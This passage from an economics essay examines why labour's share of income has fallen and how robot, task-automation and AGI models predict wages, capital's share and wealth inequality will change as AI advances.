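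Karabarbounis and Neiman knew that most earlier estimates were below 1, but they cited simulations by León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman in which estimates from a single country's history were much too low when the true σ was above 1. That is a reason to distrust some of the older studies, but it applies less to Oberfield and Raval, who compared factories at a point in time. However, manufacturing is a small part of a modern economy, and substitution may be easier in services. On balance, the evidence favours a σ below 1 but doesn't establish a particular value.

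### Profits, trade and unions

Labour's share can also fall without any change in technology or capital. If companies gain the power to charge more than their costs, part of output becomes pure profit, and the shares of both labour and capital shrink. Raising the markup, the ratio of price to cost, from 1 to 1.085 would lower labour's share from 64 to 59 per cent, which matches the whole worldwide decline.

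Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) separates the cost of capital from pure profit, whereas economists had often treated everything not paid to workers as income from capital. Barkai calculated the cost of American companies' capital by multiplying its value by the return that investors require. By this measure, capital's share fell along with labour's, and pure profit's share rose to offset both declines. This is hard to reconcile with a σ above 1 and ever more capital, which together should have raised capital's share.

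Investment raises the same difficulty. If firms were replacing workers with computers on a large scale, they should have been investing more, as a World Economic Forum article (2015) argued. Karabarbounis and Neiman had used investment rates to calculate capital's share and found no general increase. They accepted that higher markups must have caused part of the fall in labour's share, but their estimate of σ barely changed when they allowed for this.

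Karabarbounis and Neiman returned to the problem in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), where they subtracted wages and the estimated cost of capital from American output and examined the remainder. Suppose output is 100, wages are 60, and the measured capital stock is 300 with a cost of 10 per cent a year. The remaining 10 could be pure profit, or it could be the return on another 100 of capital that statisticians missed, such as software, designs and brands. Alternatively, the measured capital may really cost 13.3 per cent a year.

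They were sceptical of the profit explanation because it implies that profits rise almost automatically whenever interest rates fall. Missing capital could account for recent decades, but in the 1960s it would have to exceed half of the capital stock, which they found less plausible. They thought a wrong estimate of the cost of capital was the most promising explanation, though they admitted that nobody had explained why the error varies as it does. Barkai's result also depends on the estimated cost of capital. If the return investors require fell less than bond yields did, much of the rise in pure profit disappears.

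Trade is a weaker explanation, at least in its simplest form, in which rich countries specialise in industries that use little labour and China takes over the rest. More than 90 per cent of the fall in Karabarbounis and Neiman's data happened within industries, and labour's share also fell in China, India and Mexico. A company that moves only its labour-intensive stages abroad would still lower labour's share within its industry, but Karabarbounis and Neiman found that countries whose trade had grown more did not generally have larger falls.

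News reports often mention weaker unions as a cause, as GDN Online did when it covered the American figures for 2026. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, weaker unions cannot lower labour's share in the long run, because lower wage demands lead to more jobs and investment, and the share returns to its original level. In practice, unions also bargain over profits, as they did on the sugar estates of Mauritius. Where they lose that power, income moves from workers to owners with no change in technology.

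### The accounts compared when σ is below 1

If σ is 0.6, in the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range, cheaper machines make the worldwide fall in labour's share harder to explain. A 25 per cent drop in the price of investment goods would reduce capital's share by about a tenth and raise labour's from 64 to between 67 and 68 per cent. Other causes would then have to account for a fall of more than eight points instead of five. Piketty's mechanism would also reverse, with a rising ratio of capital to income lowering capital's share.

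The American figures allow a rough test of what remains. Between early 2000 and mid-2026, the ratio of non-labour income to labour income rose by about 1.75 per cent a year. If capital per worker grew at 2 per cent a year, the share rule gives the bias needed to produce that rise at different values of σ.

| σ | Effect of more capital per worker on U/Q | Bias needed to explain the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
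| 0.3 | −4.7% a year | 6.4% a year |
| 0.6 | −1.3% a year | 3.1% a year |
| 0.9 | −0.2% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 1.25 | +0.4% a year | 1.4% a year |

Even at Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, capital accumulation explains less than a quarter of the rise in capital's share in the United States. To explain the whole rise, capital per worker would have had to grow at nearly 9 per cent a year.

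These results are consistent with Meade's hypothesis but don't establish it. The bias in the last column is what remains after subtracting the effect of accumulation, so it also includes any rise in markups, loss of workers' bargaining power or error in measuring income. If automation lowered σ, as Meade guessed it might, this unexplained part would be larger still. Showing that labour-saving progress was responsible requires evidence that machines took over particular kinds of work and that labour's share fell where they did.

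## Models of machines and AI that replace workers, 2013 to 2026

The share rule puts all labour-saving progress into one number, the bias, without explaining where it comes from. Since 2013 economists have built models in which machines take over particular kinds of work. In several of these models, labour's share falls even when most capital is a poor substitute for workers.

### Robots that do a worker's job

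In 2013 Lawrence Summers, an economist at Harvard, proposed a small change to the production function. Atkinson writes it as

Y = F(K1, A·L + B·K2)

K1 is ordinary capital, such as buildings and lorries, which firms always need, and K2 is robots. Each worker supplies A units of effective labour, and each unit of robots supplies B.

Ignoring depreciation, a unit of effective labour costs w/A from a worker and r/B from a robot. While the wage is low, firms employ only people, and accumulation raises w relative to r in the usual way. This stops when w/r reaches A/B. If the wage rose any further relative to the return, firms would switch to robots, so the ratio stays at A/B and the shares follow:

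Q/U = (A/B) ÷ (K/L)

Suppose A/B is 10. When capital per worker is 30, Q/U is one third and labour receives 25 per cent of output. If capital per worker rises to 90, Q/U falls to one ninth and labour's share falls to 10 per cent.

The elasticity between ordinary capital and effective labour affects only how soon firms begin to use robots, so it does not appear in this formula. But for capital as a whole, σ has become infinite, because capital per worker can triple without changing w/r.

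If F has constant returns, the wage also stops rising. Output per worker grows 2.5 times as capital per worker rises from 30 to 90, and owners receive all of the increase. Better robots make workers worse off. If F has an elasticity of 1 and gives half of output to ordinary capital, doubling B raises the return on capital by 41 per cent and cuts the wage by 29 per cent, which is Meade's extreme case, where workers lose absolutely.

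Atkinson thought A/B depended partly on investment decisions, since whoever invested in raising B could have invested in making workers more productive instead. A also depends on what people value. A drone can deliver a meal to a housebound person, but it can't provide the company that a person delivering it would. He therefore wanted governments to take an explicit interest in the direction of technical change.

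### Automation task by task

Summers's robots can do anything a worker does, but in task models machines can do only some tasks. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) divide production into tasks such as welding, record-keeping and supervision. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so each task receives a fixed share of spending. If there are 100 equally important tasks and machines do 35 of them, capital's share is 35 per cent, however much capital there is. If machines take over another eight, it rises to 43 per cent.

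This expresses Meade's labour-saving bias exactly. Accumulation has no effect on the shares, so the whole change comes from technology. Karabarbounis and Neiman left out this change when they held the weight of capital, *a*, constant. With σ at 1, their formula reduces to U = *a*.

Moll and colleagues put enough automation into their model to raise capital's share of income in the United States from 34.5 to 43 per cent between 1980 and 2014, as in the data. Their results therefore show what else would have happened if automation had caused the rise, but cannot test whether it did. They assumed that machines did the newly automated tasks 30 per cent more cheaply. This raises productivity by only 2.5 per cent (8.5 per cent of tasks times 30 per cent), but output rises by 11 per cent because capital also grows. The return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent, and average wages are 3 per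 cent lower in 2020 and 1 per cent lower in the long run.

Wages can fall while output rises because workers and owners divide the productivity gain between them. Technical progress still equals the growth of the wage multiplied by labour's share of income, plus the growth of v, the cost of using capital, multiplied by capital's share.

If new saving brings v back to its old level, workers eventually receive the whole gain, and wages rise by 3.8 per cent (2.5 ÷ 0.655). If v stays 10 per cent higher, owners take 3.45 points, more than the whole gain, and wages fall by about 1.5 per cent.

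The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which is how much more wealth people will hold when the return rises. In the textbook growth model it is infinite, since households keep saving until the return is back where it started. Moll and colleagues assume that fortunes sometimes disappear, because heirs spend them or businesses fail, and that people must then start saving again out of their wages. In their model, households together hold more wealth only if the return is permanently higher. Capital supply is still quite elastic in their calibration, with a one-percentage-point rise in the return increasing it by roughly half, but making it less than infinitely elastic is enough to turn a long-run gain in wages into a small loss.

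A higher return also helps explain why American investment did not boom. If the return had not changed, capital would have had to grow by 25 per cent relative to output to produce the observed shares. In the calibration it grows by 15 per cent, because the higher return accounts for part of the increase in capital's share.

### Higher returns and the concentration of wealth

Meade's inequality formula held the ownership of property constant while income shifted from earnings to property. Moll and colleagues calculated this composition effect for the United States in 1980, when the top 1 per cent received 15.3 per cent of capital income and 8.3 per cent of labour income. A one-point rise in capital's share of income would have raised the top 1 per cent's share of total income by 0.07 points. The group's actual share doubled from 10 to 20 per cent between 1980 and 2012.

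The same one-point shift would have added 0.41 points in Meade's Britain, where property was much more concentrated. His mechanism was stronger there, but it cannot explain much of the American rise.

Higher returns have a larger effect because successful investors build up their fortunes faster, which concentrates wealth over time. In a fuller version of the model with risky investments, automation raises the share of the top 1 per cent's income that goes to the richest tenth of that group from about 35 to 45 per cent. This is about three quarters of the rise in inequality at the top that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated.

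Moll and colleagues also found that the return on American business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, even as safe interest rates fell. But higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have had the same effect at the top of the distribution. The evidence that higher returns increase inequality is stronger than the evidence that automation raised those returns.

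### A lower share with a higher wage

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI is a separate kind of capital, and it must be a much closer substitute for labour to lower the wage than to lower labour's share. Firms combine ordinary capital, which receives a third of total income, with a bundle of labour and AI capital. More AI capital lowers labour's share if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital, is above 1. It lowers the wage only if σ is above 1 divided by ordinary capital's share, or about 3.

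The middle row below is Yango's own case. The other two rows use the same formulas and the same initial AI share of the bundle, 21 per cent. Ordinary capital and hours of work are constant in all three.

| σ between labour and AI | Output after 10% more AI capital | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.35% | −1.0% |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.3% | −1.6% |

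Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible because estimates for capital in general are far lower. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which builds a similar model for developing countries, points out that those estimates are for traditional capital, not AI. This is a serious gap because an AI agent that can do a whole job is more like Summers's robot than a lathe, and Yango's production function becomes Summers's as σ approaches infinity.

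Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about wages. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above this level, more automation raises output enough to raise wages too. They estimate that the share was above this level in all 12 rich countries they examined, and that its fall contributed about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

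Their American estimate implies very large savings from automation. Moving tasks worth 1 per cent of output to machines would raise output by more than 5 per cent, against 0.3 per cent in Moll and colleagues' calibration. The difference comes from the production function. With σ close to 1, Autor and Kausik's wage is roughly

w = T × Q × k^(1 − Q)

where T is the level of technology and k is capital per hour worked. A lower Q raises output only if k is above 1, and that depends on the unit of measurement. American capital per hour is over 100 in dollars, but below 1 in thousands of dollars. In the second case, with σ at 1, the same formula would make a lower labour share reduce wages. Their theorem is sound for a given production function, but the 16 per cent figure needs independent evidence on how much cheaper machines are at the tasks they take over.

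Autor and Kausik also limit their result to falls in labour's share caused by technology or capital accumulation. If the share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too. They accept that even a fall that raises average wages would increase inequality while few people own capital.

### What happens near full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can do every task. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing power they require, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

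Suppose, for example, that the elasticity is 0.5, there are three units of capital per worker, and a unit of capital does as much as a worker at any automated task.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Automation raises the wage at first, because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit output. Once 75 per cent of tasks are automated, too few remain to keep labour scarce. Any further automation pushes some workers into tasks that machines can also do, where a worker earns only as much as a machine.

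More capital can prevent this fall. With nine units per worker instead of three, the wage at 75 per cent automation would be 4. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. At full automation, the wage in the example is 1 however much capital there is, so labour's share falls as capital grows, as in the Summers model.

The example also shows why past estimates of σ are a poor guide to this transition. σ between capital and labour is 0.5 at 50 per cent automation but infinite beyond 75 per cent, even though the tasks themselves have not changed.

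Korinek and Suh simulated four futures. In the first, harder tasks always remain, automation proceeds steadily, and wages rise for ever. Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts output growth in this case at about 2 per cent a year. In the second and third, machines can do everything within 20 years or within five, and wages collapse before that point. In the fourth, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once capital has caught up.

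They also found that scarce minerals or other fixed resources could halt growth and make the fall in wages worse. If society chose to keep enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything.

### Piketty's mechanism in an automated economy

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this reasoning to Piketty in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, arguing that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Until now, capital accumulation has corrected itself, because extra hammers are worth little without extra hands. If capital had already been a good enough substitute for labour, better technology would have made growth accelerate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

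Once robots can replace labour entirely, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, so returns stay high and capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Income inequality then approaches wealth inequality, as it does in Meade's formula when nobody has earnings. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

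They expect inequality to keep growing after that, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that others cannot. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is combining imported machines with underused labour.

In this account, saving has the effect that Piketty described only after labour-saving technology has raised σ above 1. Trammell and Patel thus share Meade's starting point but reverse his guess that automation would make men and machines harder to substitute for each other.

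Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent, but disputes the argument that it would then rise to 100. For that to happen, capital would have to grow without limit relative to labour, so its return would always have to exceed depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine must earn more than 33 per cent a year, however many there already are. A shortage of land or energy could bring the return below that level and stop accumulation.

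The point about scarce resources is strong, and Korinek and Suh's results support it. Trammell and Patel anticipate it and reply that natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, although they expect that share to rise eventually. Obsolescence is a weaker objection. A machine becomes obsolete because a better or cheaper one replaces it, so its owner loses money but can buy the same capacity for less next year. Machines would also stop becoming obsolete if they stopped improving.

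In the Summers model, perfect substitution alone does not make labour worthless, contrary to another of Albrecht's claims. The wage remains A/B times the return on capital, and labour's share reaches zero only if capital grows without limit.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a progressive global tax on capital. Albrecht answers that savers would then accumulate less, which would lower wages while production still relied on labour. The size of this effect depends on how elastic the supply of capital is. If it is infinitely elastic, workers bear the tax in the long run. In *Uneven Growth*, supply is less elastic, so owners of capital bear part of the tax.

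In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but thinks the premises are unlikely to all be true. They require people to keep control of far more capable machines, and every government to respect human property rights indefinitely. He also doubts that inequality would be the main problem in such a rich economy, since a very small tax could support everyone. Tom Holden, whose reply he discusses, thinks inequality in consumption is what matters and would tax consumption instead.

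### Estimates for AI capital

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate how AI capital combines with different kinds of labour in the United States. They divide workers into those with and without a college degree and group the inputs in stages.

| Inputs compared | Estimated elasticity |
| --- | --- |
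| Graduates and equipment | 0.24 |
| AI capital and the graduate-equipment group | 0.89 |
| Non-graduates and the group containing graduates, equipment and AI | 2.7 |

An elasticity of 0.89 makes AI a mild complement to graduates and their equipment. When Luduvice and Pinheiro halve the price of AI in their model, the stock of AI capital grows by 89 per cent, output grows by 1 per cent, and graduates' wages rise relative to other workers'. Total spending on AI capital falls by about 5 per cent, because its quantity does not quite double. At this elasticity, cheaper AI alone would slightly reduce the share of income that goes to its owners.

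These estimates provide little evidence about machines that replace whole jobs. AI accounts for only 2.4 per cent of the group it belongs to. The usable series for AI equipment was too short, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used computers and peripherals instead, most of which have done nothing like a worker's job. They also assumed no direct substitution between AI and non-graduates. The figure of 2.7 therefore measures how readily firms replace non-graduates with the whole group of other inputs.

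AI's abilities have improved quickly since those data were collected. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a professional. The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 (Mazeika and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*) to 41.3 per cent in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

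Such a score is closer to the proportion of tasks that machines can do, the first column of the Korinek and Suh example, though it covers only remote freelance work. It does not measure σ, because the index involves no change in wages or machine prices and no firm choosing how many people to employ. A rise in the proportion of tasks that machines can do is labour-saving progress in Meade's sense once firms find the machines cheaper than workers. Its effect on wages then depends on the savings at each task, how fast capital grows and how much work remains that only people can do.
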